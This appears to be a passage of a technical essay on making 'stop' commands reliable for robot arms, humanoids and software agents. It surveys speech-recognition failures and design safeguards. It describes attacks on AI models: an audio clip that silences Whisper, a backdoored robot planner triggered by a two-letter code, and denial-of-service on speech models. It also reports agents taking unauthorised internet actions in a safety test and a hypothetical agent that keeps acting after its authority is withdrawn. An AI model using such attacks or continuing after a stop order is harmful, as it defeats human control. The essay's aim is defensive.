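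Adding speaker verification to the release word would help against the television but not against a cloned voice. Replacing "okay" with a rare phrase would prevent most accidents, but an attacker could record the phrase. A spoken release could reasonably be part of a longer procedure, in which the user says the phrase and an authorised person then turns a key, though the key would provide nearly all the security.

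The rule makes each prank more disruptive. If an attendant has to walk ten minutes to reset a delivery robot, one shouted word takes the robot out of service for at least that long. One possible compromise is the approach of the Polish railways, where a forged signal stops the train, but two people who can talk to each other and know the situation get it moving again within minutes. A remote operator with cameras and a secure login could restart a delivery robot in the same way. The operator would need to see the whole area around the robot, including underneath it, because a person it has knocked down may not be visible from the front.

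Requiring a reset key is hardest on a disabled person who lives alone, because they may be unable to reach it and could be left with a motionless robot arm in front of their face. A spoken release would solve that problem but would let any loudspeaker move the arm towards them. A switch worked by, for example, a head movement or a puff of breath into a tube would be better. The same switch could also stop the arm, so the maker should connect it to both functions. If the person cannot use any switch reliably, a remote carer could release the arm after looking through its camera.

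The everyday pause command is an exception to the rule because the user can end the pause by voice. An attacker could forge the word that ends it, so the arm should move slowly afterwards. If the arm started to move at the wrong moment, the user would need to say "stop" to trigger an emergency stop. No spoken word should be able to move the arm after an emergency stop.

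## Blocked and misheard commands

An attacker can block a genuine stop command as well as forge one. Noise, a dead microphone or a transcription error can also block a command without an attacker. A forged "stop" is obvious because the machine halts and somebody has to reset it. A blocked "stop" gives no such sign, because an arm with a dead detector works normally until someone says "stop" and it keeps moving. A false release, which lets a stopped machine move again, is the only forgery as dangerous as a blocked stop.

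The failure can also go unnoticed for a long time. If emergencies come at random, about once per 1,000 hours of use, a microphone that fails today will be discovered only after another 1,000 hours of use on average, unless somebody tests it first. A fault that causes several false halts an hour, by contrast, is noticed the same day.

*Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), which lists the main risks for each type of AI agent that acts on sound, treats missed commands as a lesser concern for robots. It lists missed events and false alarms for agents that monitor their surroundings, but for robots it lists obeying a bystander and acting on ambiguous references. Those worries are sensible when the request is to fetch something, but a robot ought to obey a bystander who says "stop".

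### Ordinary causes

Noise, echo, the robot's own speech and objects in front of a camera can all block a command. In a room with hard walls, reflections of a word reach the microphone slightly after the word itself. "Stop" has a short gap before the "t" and ends abruptly. Reflections fill the gap and the silence after the word, so the sound matches the training recordings less well. Training on recordings made in tiled kitchens and bathrooms should help, as should a microphone close to the user.

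*Building for Speech* (Addlesee, Papaioannou and Lemon, 2023) traces many speech failures in social robots to the design of the robots themselves. For example, a robot's own cooling fan is a source of noise when it sits next to the microphone.

A muted microphone is a simpler fault and probably a common one. People mute devices for a private conversation and forget to unmute them. This matters little on a smart speaker, which at worst fails to play a song, but on a robot arm it disables the voice stop. The arm should therefore be unable to move near anyone while its microphone is muted.

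A lost connection blocks only commands that travel over it. It would disable the spoken stop on the arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*. If that arm had already halted, it would keep waiting, because the "OKAY" it needs would not register. The wheelchair-mounted arm would still stop, because its stop command runs on the device, but it could no longer fetch. Xiao and Cossovich plan to run ordinary requests on the device too.

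Designers can also block commands on purpose to prevent forgeries. In one of their test instructions, Steinberg and Gal told the robot's language model to log an alarm from an unverified voice and carry on with its task. If a visitor shouted "stop" at such a robot, it would log the shout and keep moving.

### Misheard words

A system that transcribes speech and then searches the text can miss "stop" if the transcription program writes a different word or leaves the word out. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) counted these errors separately for nine dictation systems. In quiet English recordings, the systems got 1.9% to 5.8% of words wrong and left out another 1.1% to 2.7%. Adding the two for each system gives a total of 3.2% to 8.3% for these recordings and 9.8% to 15.8% for other languages.

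These figures are averages over all dictated words, so they do not give a miss rate for a shouted "stop", but they show that current transcription still loses ordinary words in good conditions. Turning on a fan made little difference, and most systems lost slightly fewer words with it on. However, a steady fan is an easy kind of noise, so a good result with one does not show that a system can handle motors or other voices.

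Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to choosing a speech recognition model. Pekarek-Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to Robots*, found that models with similar scores on standard benchmarks varied significantly in performance, bias and tendency to invent words, so a maker who chooses by benchmark score may pick the wrong model for a particular user.

In a pilot study of Haru, a tabletop robot that holds conversations, *Ain't Misbehavin'* (2024) found speech recognition errors in 95 of 396 turns. The participants were not native English speakers. The language model usually stayed on topic despite the errors, but in one conversation the recogniser confused "choking" with "joking", and the model gave a reply that the researchers classed as an ethical violation. A speaker can correct such a mistake in the next turn of a conversation, but a person with a robot arm pressing on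 their throat may be unable to repeat a misheard command.

Wrong actions follow some misheard words more often than others. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (2026) examined transcription errors in voice agents that operate software tools. A wrong action followed in 20 of 42 cases where a negation such as "not" was misheard, but in only 19 of 201 cases where a function word (a small grammatical word such as "the") was misheard. The difference is large, although the categories overlap and the counts do not prove that the misheard word caused the action.

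A spoken stop command should not depend on a negation. If a recogniser drops the first word of "don't move", the robot receives the command "move", which is worse than not hearing the command at all. "Do not do that" is one of the phrases that stop the software agent OpenClaw. It works as a typed message but would be a poor spoken command for the same reason.

### Misheard instructions to robots

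Sihan Jia and Oliver Lemon investigated whether transcription errors make robots less safe in *When Robots Mishear Us* (2026). They simulated the errors instead of recording people, and inserted them into two existing safety benchmarks. SafeAgentBench tests whether AI models that plan household tasks avoid dangerous ones. POEX consists of attacks on such models. According to *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a POEX attack succeeds only if the model agrees to a harmful request and produces a plan the robot has the skills to carry out.

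Jia and Lemon found that transcription errors can lead models to accept and execute harmful instructions. Some errors preserve a sentence's structure but make its meaning ambiguous in a harmful way. In an invented example, "put the pan on the stove" is transcribed as "put the can on the stove", which could make a sealed can burst. Both are well-formed household instructions, so the wording of the second gives no sign of a transcription error. An error could also hide the word that would have made the model refuse.

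*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* warns that researchers overestimate the danger if they count every instruction that a system fails to refuse as physical harm, because the planner must also produce a workable plan and the robot must be able to carry it out. Simulated errors can show what happens after a given error, but not how often a microphone in a real kitchen produces it.

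The study's benchmarks consist of instructions to do something, for which refusing is the safe response. The study does not measure how often a recogniser misses the word "stop" or what a robot does then, and refusing a stop command is dangerous. A model that became more cautious about unclear speech and asked the user to repeat it would probably do better on these benchmarks, but it could also miss more stop commands. Makers should therefore test refusal and stopping separately, and not use a good refusal score as evidence that the stop command works.

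An obvious remedy is to have a second model read the transcript and correct it. This works much better on wrong words than on missing ones. *agentic-ger* (2026) used a language model to correct technical terms in long recordings. In English transcripts by the recogniser Whisper, it reduced wrong words by 6.4% and missing words by 0.4%. The figures for Chinese were 21.3% and 3.0%. According to the paper, this is because a wrong word often leaves an implausible phrase that the model can find. A missing word may leave nothing odd in the transcript, and if the whole utterance was "stop", missing it leaves no text at all.

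Correcting transcripts with a language model can remove words that the recogniser got right. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) tested such correction on Chinese speech. Simply asking a model to correct the transcripts raised the character error rate from 5.06% to 53.10%, mostly because the model added text. A version with several checks lowered the original rate slightly, to 4.69%, but missing characters rose from 0.29% to 0.49%.

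A robot should therefore search the raw transcript for "stop" before any correction, and halt if the word is there. It could also search the corrected text, in case the recogniser wrote "top" and the correction model changed it to "stop". The correction model could then add a stop command but not delete one.

### Deliberate blocking

The simplest way to block a spoken command is to drown it out with noise. Loud rotors had the same effect in the drone tests, but an attacker can choose when to make the noise.

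Masking is harder when the microphone is much closer to the user than to the loudspeaker, because sound intensity falls roughly with the square of the distance. If the microphone is half a metre from the user's mouth and 4 metres from the loudspeaker, the loudspeaker needs 64 times the power of the voice to be equally loud at the microphone. If the mouth and the loudspeaker are both 2 metres away, equal power is enough. Indoors, reflections reduce the advantage of a close microphone, but one on the headrest of a wheelchair is still much harder to mask than one on the base of the robot. Masking is the easiest attack to notice, since everyone in the room can hear it.

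An attack can also make the recogniser output nothing. *Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 0.64-second sound that does this to the Whisper model. Whisper ends each transcript with a special marker. When the sound is played before speech, the model produces this marker first and returns an empty transcript. The sound probably resembles static to a person.

Raina and colleagues tested eight versions of Whisper, with a separate attack sound for each. Whisper returned no text for more than 97% of the speech samples, which normally produced about 18 words on average. A random sound of the same length had no effect, so the attack does not work by covering the voice. The samples that Whisper still transcribed tended to be long. The researchers did not test single words, but their results give no reason to think that a "stop" command would escape the attack because it is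 short.

The researchers needed detailed access to the model to construct the attack sound, and they added it to the recordings digitally, directly before the speech. An attacker in a room would have to get the sound through a loudspeaker and a microphone intact, and play it before a shout that nobody can predict. The attack is also specific to Whisper, since a small keyword spotter has no end-of-transcript marker to exploit. The smart ring tested by Ding, Wang and colleagues transcribes stop commands with Whisper, so the attack could in principle apply to it, though nobody seems to have tried.

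Raina and colleagues suggest transcribing with several different models as a defence. A robot could also compare the transcript with the sound, which takes less computation. If the microphone picks up a second of speech-like sound and the recogniser returns no text, the robot should slow down.

*From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (2026) reports that low-frequency sound can disrupt language models that take in audio directly, reducing the accuracy of six models by up to 67 percentage points. Listeners barely noticed the sound, rating its audibility at 1.33 on average, compared with 1.17 for clean audio. The paper's defence detects the unusual low frequencies and requests a second recording, which raised accuracy under attack from 28.5% to 46.1%. The tests used general audio tasks, not stop commands. For an emergency stop, detecting the attack is more useful than requesting a second recording,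 because the robot can slow down without waiting for the user to repeat anything.

If a robot switches off its microphone while it talks, an attacker could also block every spoken stop command by keeping it talking. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) lists a recent denial-of-service attack on speech language models under the title "Never stop speaking".

Gesture commands can also be blocked. Researchers have printed patterns on clothing that cause some person detectors to miss the wearer, and a strong light aimed at a camera lens can wash out the image. A pattern usually works only against particular detectors and from a limited range of angles. An attacker would also have to supply the clothes, since the person who wants to stop the robot has no reason to wear them. A light is more practical but needs a line of sight to the camera.

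Everyday conditions are a bigger concern than attacks for most users. Xiao and Cossovich found that changes in lighting and background made their robot arm deliver objects less successfully. Several cameras help against both attacks and accidents, especially if one measures depth. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns that false evidence from one channel, such as a camera or microphone, can spread when a system merges its channels. Voice and gesture detectors should therefore decide separately, with either able to halt the robot, so that a spoken stop command still works when the camera is blinded.

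The attacks described so far act on the sensor's input. An attacker could also tamper with the model itself, so that it works normally until a hidden trigger appears. 24 Kanal's *Інженери змогли обманути робота так, щоб той відрізав пальці користувача*, a Ukrainian news report, describes such an attack on a robot's planning model. The researchers asked the robot to slice an apple. When they ended the request with a two-letter code, the altered model replaced the last step of the plan, and the robot used a plastic knife on a plastic hand.

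That attack changed a planner, but the same kind of tampering could make a detector ignore "stop" after a certain sound. The attacker would need access to the model before or during installation, for example by publishing it for others to download. Ordinary tests would not reveal the fault because the testers do not know the trigger. The researchers' defence, which checks a plan step by step before the robot acts, would not help, since a missed "stop" produces no plan to check. The maker should get the detector from a source it trusts, verify at every start that the file has not changed, and run a second detector from a different source alongside it.

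### Turning silence into a halt

In most of the prototypes, the machine may continue when the detector sends no signal. A safer design lets the machine move only while it keeps receiving evidence that a stop command would get through.

A heartbeat is a short message that a device sends at regular intervals to show that it is working. If the messages stop, the receiver halts the machine. Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Athena*, built a radio stop of this kind for a 50-kilogram tracked rescue robot. A handheld remote control sends the state of its stop button about 20 times a second over two short-range radio links and about nine times a second over LoRa, a slower long-range link.

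If the robot receives nothing on any of the three links for 300 milliseconds, it cuts power to the motors. The circuit supplies power only while the receiver holds a signal on, so unplugging the receiver also stops the robot. At its top speed of 1.5 metres a second, Athena would travel 45 centimetres in those 300 milliseconds before it began to slow down.

Fabian and colleagues switched the stop on and off 1,000 times in each of five scenarios and measured the delay.

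| Scenario | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view, 12 metres | 8 ms | 29 ms |
| Behind a pillar, 3 metres | 8 ms | 113 ms |
| Through a glass door, 12 metres | 8 ms | 62 ms |
| Through a building wall, 12 metres | 33 ms | 128 ms |
| Clear view, 12 metres, LoRa only | 249 ms | 268 ms |

These results are strong evidence that the radio link is quick. However, the researchers timed how long power took to come back after they released the stop, not how long it took to go off, because a fading voltage and the 300-millisecond rule would have blurred the measurement. That is reasonable for measuring the radio, but it leaves the automatic cut-off untimed. They also don't report the number of unwanted stops. Even if all 1,000 attempts in a scenario succeeded, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%.

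Choosing a timeout involves the same kind of trade-off as choosing a detection threshold. Suppose a single link sends 20 messages a second and loses 10% of them at random. If the robot halts after three lost messages in a row, or about 150 milliseconds, it will halt by mistake about 65 times an hour. If it waits for six, or about 300 milliseconds, it will halt by mistake about once in 15 hours. In practice, losses come in bursts, for example when someone walks behind a wall, so mistaken halts would be more frequent. Using several links helps as long as they do not fail together. Athena's two faster links use the same radio band, which makes the slow third link more valuable.

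A spoken stop can use the same principle. The detector would send the motor controller a heartbeat message every 50 milliseconds, and the arm would halt after 300 milliseconds without one. At 25 centimetres a second, the arm would travel 7.5 centimetres in that time. Xiao and Cossovich's prototype runs its detector on a laptop, so with a heartbeat it would halt if the laptop crashed.

But a heartbeat shows only that the program is running and the link works. It would continue even if the microphone were muted, so the system also needs to test itself. The robot can test the microphone by playing a short tone and checking that the microphone picks it up. It can then test the detector by feeding in a stored recording of "stop" and checking the score, without saying the word aloud. With a test every ten minutes, a fault that arises at random would go undetected for five minutes on average, instead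 of 1,000 hours. Testing just before each movement towards a person is better still. The detector must continue to accept real commands during the test.

A self-test run in a quiet moment will not detect noise that starts a second later. A monitor can measure background sound continuously and slow the arm when it becomes too loud for the system to pick out a normal voice. Similarly, an occlusion monitor checks that the person's face and hands are in the camera's view. The robot can often predict from the arm's position when the arm itself will block the view.

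| What blocks the command | Heartbeat | Self-test | Noise or occlusion monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed program or lost link | Reveals it within the timeout | Reveals it at the next test | No |
| Muted or broken microphone | No | Reveals it at the next test | Only if it treats total silence as a fault |
| Loud noise | No | Only if the noise is present during the test | Reveals it |
| Person outside the camera's view | No | No | Reveals it |
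| Sound that silences the recogniser | No | Only if the sound is present during the test | Perhaps, if the sound is unusual |
| Tampered model with a hidden trigger | No | No | No |

A hold-to-run control avoids all six problems because it doesn't have to recognize speech or gestures. The machine moves only while a person holds down a switch, so someone who faints, drops the control or jumps back stops it without having to remember a command. A frightened person may clench their hand instead of letting go, so handheld controls for industrial robots often have a three-position switch that stops the robot when it is released or squeezed hard.

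Holding a switch is tiring, and some users of assistive arms cannot do it. A head or breath switch may suit them, at least if they only have to hold it for the last few centimetres before the cup reaches their face. People also tape down switches that must be held, just as they bypass other safeguards that slow their work. The radar-controlled arm works on the same principle, slowing to a standstill unless the user keeps gesturing, but it has no switch to tape down.

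### The price of extra halts

Every check that halts the arm without a stop command adds false alarms. With the invented costs used earlier to compare thresholds, a monitor that halts the arm once an hour is worth having only if it lowers the miss probability by at least ten percentage points. Suppose a noisy kitchen raises the miss probability to 40% for a tenth of the time. Halting the arm during the noise would lower the overall miss probability by 4 percentage points (0.1 × 0.40), which justifies at most 0.4 halts an hour. A blender alone might cause more than that. Slowing the arm is less disruptive than halting it, so it is usually the better first response to noise and occlusion. A missing heartbeat or a failed self-test should halt the arm completely, because the voice stop may not be working at all.

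These checks also let anyone who can jam a radio link, cover a camera or make enough noise stop the machine without imitating a voice. Blocking a stop command therefore has the same effect as forging one. This is a good tradeoff for an arm beside a wheelchair, because an attacker can cause a nuisance but can no longer keep the arm moving after its user says "stop". It is much less appealing for a drone or any other machine that is unsafe when it halts.

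An attacker could use jamming to halt a delivery robot so often, say 20 times a day, that the owner switches off the heartbeat check. The same jamming would then block genuine stop commands. The maker should therefore let the owner disable a check only if the robot's top speed is lowered. The robot should also display why it halted, for example "Stopped because the microphone is too noisy", so that the owner looks for a source of noise instead of assuming the detector is defective.

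The robot arm should not resume full speed as soon as the noise ends, because somebody may have shouted "stop" during the noise without the detector picking it up. If the arm only slowed down, it can speed up gradually to give the user time to repeat the command. If it halted completely, it should wait for a person to confirm that nobody tried to stop it.

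## What must happen after the command is recognised

A system can recognise a stop command correctly and keep moving, as the two humanoids in *CoEvolve* did for almost half a metre. It can also hurt someone by halting, for example if a walking robot loses power and falls on the person who said "stop". The outcome depends on which part of the system receives the command and on what the machine does as it halts.

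### The motor controller or the AI model

In a robot arm run by a vision-language-action (VLA) model, the detector can send a "stop" to the motor controller, which ignores the model's output, brakes the joints and holds them still. Xiao and Cossovich's wheelchair-mounted arm bypasses its model in this way. Alternatively, the software can give "stop" to the model as a new instruction, or delete the old instruction without replacing it. This is tempting because the model already accepts instructions in words.

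Passing the stop command to the model that controls the robot would probably fail. Developers train these models on recordings that pair an instruction with the movements of a completed task, and some developers delete the moments when the robot stood still, so the models have no examples of doing nothing.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested six trained models in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, such as turning on the stove or putting a bowl on a plate. Each model started from the same 200 arrangements of objects. With an empty instruction, the arm moved in all 1,200 episodes. Five models completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94% of episodes, depending on the model. The sixth rarely completed a task, but its gripper went to the stove in 198 of its 200 episodes.

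Two of the models also received impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese". Neither ever held still, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of episodes. When told to do a different task that was possible, both models did it more than 90% of the time. For these two models, the instruction determined which task the arm performed, but not whether it moved.

When Jang and colleagues added the sentence "if no task is given do not move", all six models still moved every time, and three completed more unrequested tasks than they had without it.

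The study measured whether a robot starts moving. It did not test the word "stop" or what happens when an instruction is withdrawn partway through a task. But if a model starts moving with no instruction, it is unlikely to halt when its instruction is withdrawn.

A hold command from outside the model worked much better. When an order to stay still replaced the model's output, the arm moved a few millimetres at most. This is the result a stop command needs to achieve, and it is unsurprising because the model no longer controlled the motors.

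Even a model that obeyed "stop" could respond late, because many VLA models output several movements at once and the software may carry out the whole batch before it runs the model again. At 20 movements a second, a batch of eight takes 0.4 seconds, during which an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels 10 centimetres. The motor controller can discard the rest of the batch immediately.

These results also complicate the reset. Deleting the interrupted plan after a stop leaves the model with an empty instruction, and all six models moved when their instruction was empty. If the reset only reconnected the model to the motors, the arm would probably start moving again by itself, which the emergency-stop standard forbids. The controller should therefore keep blocking the model after the reset until the user gives a new instruction.

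The controller must also check that the new instruction is a real one. The models moved as reliably when given the nonsense string "xxx" as when given an empty instruction, so if any text can restart the arm, speech from a television could restart it. Requiring the wake phrase before the first instruction after a reset would prevent most of these restarts.

Jang and colleagues also trained one model three times to hold still when it had no task. None of the three resulting versions completed a task when the instruction was empty or meaningless, but their arms often drifted. A drift of 5 centimetres matters when the arm is holding a cup in front of someone's face, and in the worst version the arm stayed within that distance of its starting point in only 1% to 57% of episodes, depending on the wording of the instruction.

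### Stopping halfway through a task

A model that avoids a task when starting from the beginning may still finish it when taking over partway. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, retrained a model in several ways to stop it from performing one forbidden task. In each simulated trial, the original model began the task, and a retrained model took over shortly after the start or about halfway through.

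The table shows averages over three groups of tasks. An incident is a dropped or fallen object.

| Model | Finishes the forbidden task from the start | Finishes it after taking over | Incidents after taking over | Completes permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.1% | 99.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| Trained to avoid the forbidden movements (NPO-RT) | 1.5% | 31.9% | 19.9% | 95.9% |
| Trained to return to its starting position (Refusal FT) | 0.2% | 11.6% | 4.1% | 87.8% |
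| Trained to hold still (SAFI) | 0% | 1.3% | 0% | 94.6% |

Some results were much worse than the averages. The model trained to return to its starting position never turned on the stove when it controlled the arm from the beginning, but it did so every time it took over halfway. It never finished putting a wine bottle on a rack, but something fell in 65% of the trials in which it took over that task halfway. A test that counted only finished tasks would have recorded those trials as successes.

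Liu and colleagues' own method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), trains the model on altered recordings of the forbidden task and unaltered recordings of permitted tasks. In the altered recordings, they replace every movement with an order to keep the arm still and the gripper as it is. This training cut completion after a takeover from 99.7% to 1.3%, with no recorded incidents.

The method works because the altered recordings cover the whole task. When the researchers used only examples from before the gripper closed, the model finished the forbidden task after almost every takeover, compared with 0.6% of the time when they spread the same number of examples across the whole task. A maker should likewise test a spoken stop at many points in a task, including just after the gripper closes and just before it lets go.

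SAFI differs from a stop command because it makes a model refuse one task permanently, whereas a user who says "stop" wants the arm to halt now and may want it to do the same task later. Liu and colleagues tested one type of model, in simulation only and without spoken stops, on tasks they had chosen because holding still was a safe response. Even then, the SAFI model finished one of the tasks, moving a bowl from between a plate and a small dish, in 27.5% of halfway takeovers.

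A simple program that commanded the arm to hold still kept the object in place better than any of the trained models. By the end of the trial, the object had moved 0.6 to 2.4 centimetres on average with this program and 1.5 to 4.8 centimetres with SAFI. Where holding still is safe, a spoken stop should therefore trigger a fixed hold in the motor controller rather than depend on a trained response.

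### When holding still is unsafe

Holding still suits an arm that is carrying a closed bottle across a room, but an arm that holds still while tilting a cup at someone's mouth keeps pouring, and one that is pressing on someone's chest may keep pressing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an unstable object or existing contact may call for a controlled movement, such as putting the object down or backing away.

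The designer should choose these movements in advance and keep them small. The arm could brake first and then level the cup. If its joint sensors detect contact, it could stop pushing and let the person move it away by hand. It would still support its own weight so that it doesn't sink onto them. Backing away automatically is riskier, because the arm may hit something behind it or pull on a sleeve caught in the gripper.

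Cutting the power is not a safe default for every arm, because some grippers open without power and would drop what they hold. But an arm that keeps moving after a command to hold still is more dangerous than a dropped cup. The controller should therefore measure whether the joints have stopped, and cut the power to a fixed arm that is still moving after, say, 0.3 seconds. The two humanoids in *CoEvolve* needed a similar check but a different last resort, because they might have fallen without power.

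### Why a walking robot can fall when it stops

A fixed robot arm is bolted in place and has brakes that can hold it up without power. A humanoid stays upright only while its motors keep making small corrections at the ankles, knees and hips, so it can fall if the power is cut. Ding and colleagues call this problem the "fail-passive gap", because machine standards generally assume that a machine without power is safe.

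Keeping the power on doesn't guarantee a safe stop, because braking too hard can also tip the robot over. A robot with both feet on the ground can slow down quickly, but one that is mid-step usually has to put its foot down first. The person who says "stop" can't be expected to wait for the right moment, so engineers have to plan for the slowest case.

In Ding and colleagues' work cell, the humanoid took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to rest. Adding the slowest response of the light curtain, safety controller and radio link brought the total to about 1.1 seconds, and a spoken stop would take longer. In 1.1 seconds, a robot walking at 1 metre a second could get about 1.1 metres closer to someone.

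The researchers also cut the robot's communication link in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is a good sign, but 12 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%.

The main obstacle to certifying such a stop is that its failure rate is unknown. Ding and colleagues use a conventional Siemens emergency stop for comparison, in which two heavy-duty switches cut the power. Engineers can calculate that this part of the system will fail dangerously about once in 690 million hours. In the humanoid cell, balancing software replaces the switches. Nobody has established how often it fails, and it runs on an ordinary computer not built for safety functions. Industrial humanoids also have no dedicated safety standard.

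Engineers can therefore use established methods to assess the stop only up to the point where the safety controller sends the order to the balancing software. A certified voice detector would not change this, because its order would go to the same software.

### Predicting whether a robot can stop safely

If a humanoid can't always stop safely, it would help to know in advance when it can. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict when a robot picking up and delivering objects could stop safely. They recorded the robot's posture and position at many moments, then simulated a stop from each one. If the simulated robot reached a standing pose without falling or hitting anything, they labelled that moment safe.

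On five new recordings from a real robot, the program correctly identified 94.1% of the unsafe moments but raised false warnings in 30.0% of the safe ones. If the robot stopped at every warning, it would probably get little work done. The program could instead make the robot slow down or take a different path.

Most of the unsafe stops in this task were collisions, not falls. The stop routine moves the robot's arms to a default position, and they could hit something on the way. If a person leaning over the conveyor said "stop", the resulting arm movement could hit them. A humanoid that is already standing firmly should therefore keep its arms still unless it needs to move them to keep its balance.

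Sun and colleagues argue that their program can meet safety integrity level 2, a reliability rating similar to the performance levels for machine controls, because it identified over 99% of unsafe moments in simulation when set to a cautious threshold. Their argument is unconvincing because the rating applies to the whole safety function, including the computer and its faults, and a high score on simulated test data doesn't cover those. At that threshold, the program also labelled 38% of safe moments unsafe. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the program, take the more cautious view that it gives a probability, not a guarantee that anyone can certify.

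*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes Safe-Stop, a system that selects how a humanoid robot stops. It makes two estimates of whether the robot can stay upright. If both have been favourable for the last five control steps, or a tenth of a second, the robot tries to stop while staying upright. Otherwise its joints go into damping mode, in which they only resist movement, and the robot goes down.

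The upright stop succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated attempts, which started from postures and speeds taken from recorded human movement. It succeeded more than 94% of the time below 2 metres a second, but was much less reliable at 2 to 3 metres a second. Limiting speed near people would therefore make a spoken stop safer.

Safe-Stop prevents most uncontrolled falls, but it makes the robot fall more often. In a separate test of 16,161 simulated stops, a robot that always tried to stay upright would have fallen 797 times. Safe-Stop correctly chose a controlled fall in 766 of those cases, but it also chose one in 1,491 cases where the robot could have stopped upright. The total number of falls therefore rises from 797 to 2,288, all but 31 of them controlled.

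Safe-Stop replaces 766 uncontrolled falls with 2,257 controlled ones, so it reduces harm only if an uncontrolled fall is at least about three times as harmful as a controlled one. It is unclear whether damping makes a fall that much gentler, and Long and colleagues describe damping as a basic fall policy that a better one could replace.

The researchers also tested the upright stop on a real robot, triggering it near the riskiest moment of each of five movements. It failed in 5 of 90 trials on the three easiest movements and in 28 of 30 on the hardest. They did not record the robot's posture, so they inferred these failures from the same estimates they were testing, which is weaker evidence than observing the falls directly.

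The estimates use only the robot's posture and movement, so they can't account for a person standing next to it. A controlled fall may be best for the robot but still land it on the user. Until robots can control where they fall, people should stay at least the robot's height away from one that is moving fast, and the robot should slow to a speed at which it can stop without falling before it comes any closer.

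### Halting a software agent

A software agent can continue after a stop command in places where the user can't see it. Suppose an office manager has asked a voice agent to pay 40 invoices and email each supplier. After the tenth payment, she notices that the bank details are wrong and says "stop". Her command has to reach several parts of the system.

| Where | What may continue after "stop" | What halts it |
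|---|---|---|
| Interface | The agent stops talking but keeps working | Treating "stop" as an order to end the task as well as the speech |
| Running process | The agent moves on to the next invoice | Ending the process from outside the AI model |
| Queued actions | The bank carries out payments scheduled for later | Cancelling them in the bank's own system |
| Delegated tasks | A second agent keeps writing to suppliers | Ending every task that the first agent started |
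| Credentials | Anything overlooked can still log in | Revoking the passwords and access keys |

An interface can confirm a stop command while the activity it was meant to stop continues. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military system in which an operator suspends an agent's authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but a second agent keeps making changes through another service. AI agents, like robots, should report "stopped" only after confirming that nothing is still running.

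An AI agent's running process is equivalent to a robot's motors. If a "stop" command reaches only the AI model, the model has to interpret it, as with a VLA model. If the command goes to the harness that connects the model to its tools, the harness can refuse every further action, whatever the model outputs. Summer Yue similarly had to stop her OpenClaw agent at the host computer.

Revoking credentials works even on tasks that nobody remembered to cancel. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* quotes a specialist who recommends giving every agent its own access key. In an emergency, the office manager could then cut off the payment agent without disabling the one that answers customers. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky recommends credentials that expire at a set time and says delegated tasks should inherit the same limits. Otherwise, a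 second agent might keep its access after the first had lost it.

None of these steps reverses what the agent has already done, so the office manager would still have ten payments to recover. Gulf News points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent. The business therefore has to find out whether the payment is pending or complete.

Suddenly halting a software agent can also do damage, as it can with a humanoid. If an agent is moving customer records and has deleted the old copy but not yet saved the new one, ending the process could lose the data. The harness should finish or undo the current step and start no new one. This works only if the steps are short, because an agent that needs ten minutes to finish a step will seem to have ignored the order. Someone must also be able to stop the agent immediately if the step itself is dangerous.

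### Official advice on shutting down agents

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on controlling AI agents on 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes it as an interim blog post that formal guidance will eventually replace. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" quickly if an agent behaves unexpectedly.

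According to Gulf News, the NCSC warns that ending an agent's own processes may not be enough, and that organisations may also need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers that run their AI models. An agent cut off from its model can't choose new actions, but actions already queued may still run. Restricting network access can block those too, unless they are waiting in another organisation's system, such as a bank's.

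According to DIGIT, the NCSC also says agents should always run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what they can reach. A smaller sandbox makes "stop" easier to carry out because there are fewer places to check. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends naming the people responsible for an agent and monitoring its activity in real time.

The UK's AI Security Institute had to stop agents during a security test in summer 2026. Agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review. After noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It found no resulting harm outside the test. That is quick for an investigation, but an agent making one change a minute could make 60 changes in an hour.

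### The stand-down drill

An organisation can't tell from a diagram whether a stop will reach every part of an agent, so it needs a stand-down drill. Tsipursky describes one for a broadband company. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes, including a message to a contractor and an update to a customer's account, both still queued. Halfway through, the company withdraws the agent's permission. Somebody then checks independently, without accepting a green light on the agent's dashboard as evidence, whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all.

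The drill for an agent that takes spoken orders should begin with someone saying "stop" while the agent is talking, in the room where people use it. Withdrawing permission from a control panel tests everything except speech recognition, where errors are most likely. If the spoken order fails, the testers should end the task another way and record a miss.

The drill should also measure how much the agent does after the order, which is like measuring a robot's stopping distance. If an agent makes one change every two seconds and takes 20 seconds to stop, it makes about ten more changes. The testers can count these in the records of the bank or mail server, which the agent doesn't control. They should repeat the drill at different points in the task, since an agent that stops cleanly between two payments may not stop cleanly in the middle of one.

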